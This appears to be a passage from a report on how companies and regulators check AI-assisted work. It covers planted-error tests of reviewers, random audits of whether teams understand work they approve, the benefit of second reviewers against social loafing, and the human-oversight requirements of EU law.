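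| | Real errors missed per 100 real memos | Sound memos queried per 100 real memos |
|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| With planted errors | 0.5 | 9.6 |

For each additional real error she catches, she queries about 13 more sound memos. In the example, a missed error was five times as bad for her as a needless query, so by her own standard the change makes things worse. It is worthwhile only if a missed error is worse for the company than about 13 needless queries. She also has nine extra memos to read, and someone has to make sure the planted errors never reach a real payment.

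A company can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its managers miss. Suppose a manager catches 60% of the planted errors and finds 12 real errors in the same documents. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the documents contained about 20 real errors, and she missed about eight. The estimate for one manager would be rough, though. If she caught 4 of 10 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, and narrowing that range to between 30% and 50% would take about 100 planted errors.

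Real errors may well be harder to find than the ones a company plants. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors overall, but 55% of the largest and only 29% of the smallest. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. All of the reviewers missed the same seven errors, and in each of those he had deleted information. A company that plants only wrong numbers would learn little about how well its managers notice missing information.

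In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that banks plant errors in AI work, track which ones reviewers catch and share the results anonymously with the team. This is advice rather than a trial, but a bank could test it fairly easily by planting errors for some teams and not others, then re-examining a sample of the real work each team approved.

### Random audits

An audit examines a few approved documents thoroughly instead of checking them all. It can reveal errors that got through, and people who know an auditor might pick their work have a reason to check it more carefully. The bank regulators' review of foreclosure files, described earlier, revealed such errors after the fact.

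Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether people at companies that develop advanced AI understand the work they approve, rather than auditing the work itself. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and question the team responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team would get short notice and couldn't use AI to answer. The auditors would look for evidence that the team understood the work when they approved it, and would discount what the team learned while preparing. If the team failed, the company would have to hold back every release that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem.

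The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are, as with the sample of Deloitte's references. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Seventeen audits without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, so a small programme can detect a widespread problem but can't establish that work is nearly always sound. Auditors can find failures faster by concentrating on suspicious work, but they then can't use the results to tell how common failures are overall.

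Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful. They cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable verified more. That result has the same weakness as the others on felt accountability. The proposal also protects individuals from discipline if they fail, so that they will answer honestly. The main penalty is then the delay to their team's release, which may be enough if colleagues care about the release.

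Nobody had piloted these audits when the proposal appeared. In a version for managers, an auditor could ask a finance director to explain, without notes from the AI, where the three largest figures in her budget came from. But someone can understand a budget well and still miss a wrong digit, so a company that wants to know its error rate would also need to check the figures against their sources.

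### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose each of two reviewers finds 40% of the errors. If they work independently, both miss an error 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so together they find 64%. But each may relax because the other is also checking. If each then finds half as many errors, together they miss 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and find only 36%, less than the 40% one careful reviewer would find alone.

Checking usually has diminishing returns, so halving the effort may reduce detection by less than half. With the detection function from *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a reviewer who finds 40% of errors at full effort finds 25% at half effort.

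| Response to having a partner | Each finds | Together they find |
|---|---|---|
| Same effort as before | 40% | 64% |
| Half the effort, with diminishing returns | 25% | 44% |
| Half the effort, half the detection | 20% | 36% |

Two reviewers do worse than one only if each finds less than about 22.5% of the errors. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* showed diminishing returns from extra lookups, catching 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently.

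Even diligent reviewers tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer finds 70% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer then finds 40% of all errors, and two reviewers together find 55%, compared with 64% if their misses were independent.

Laboratory experiments have tested whether people make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search 320 blurry images for a rare letter E, a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The computers weren't really connected, and Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors afterwards.

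In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector in a pair could see the other's results. People working alone found about 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent people with the solo detection rate would have found about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. Individually, people in pairs did slightly better than those who worked alone, though that could be chance. Checking in pairs took twice the time and produced about twice as many false alarms, although these were rare (three per 320 images for pairs and 1.6 for people working alone).

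In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were accurate for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9 and people working alone spent 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter, pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone. First inspectors may have worked harder because they knew that someone would see their marks.

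Loafing was more serious in other studies. Cymek describes one in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked much less and found fewer defects, though the pairs still found more than people working alone. In another study, people checked documents, which is closer to a manager's work. The second reviewer spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable.

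Adding a second person to monitor automation at the same time has helped even less. In Skitka's second experiment, students in two-person crews made about as many errors as students working alone. On average, participants overlooked 31% of the events the aid missed. Two people working independently at that rate would both overlook only about 10% of those events. However, the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, and only the first could press the buttons.

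A company that adds a second reviewer would therefore do well to hide the first reviewer's findings until the second has finished, so that she doesn't just confirm them, although she then has to search the whole document again. Naming her helps too, because a request to a whole team lets everyone assume that somebody else will deal with it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a 2023 trial of this at Meta, on the code of 12,500 programmers. When a programmer asked only a team for a review, the system also named one suitable person in half of the cases. Those changes spent 11.6% less time in review, but reviewers didn't spend significantly more or less time looking at each one. The trial didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it shows only that naming someone gets a review done sooner.

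### What European law requires beyond a signature

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Where the law allows such decisions, people can in most cases ask for a human to intervene. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't assume that an employee's signature avoids Article 22 when the software has in effect made the decision. The article could apply to rejecting a job applicant but not to approving an ordinary budget.

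Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to create this awareness, and warns that providers may settle for a notice. In Skitka's experiment, a one-word reminder didn't help, but training that explained the bias reduced one kind of error. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Neither the Act nor the amendment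 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a regulator who wanted to know whether a company's reviewers really check the output would have to plant errors or re-examine a sample of their decisions.
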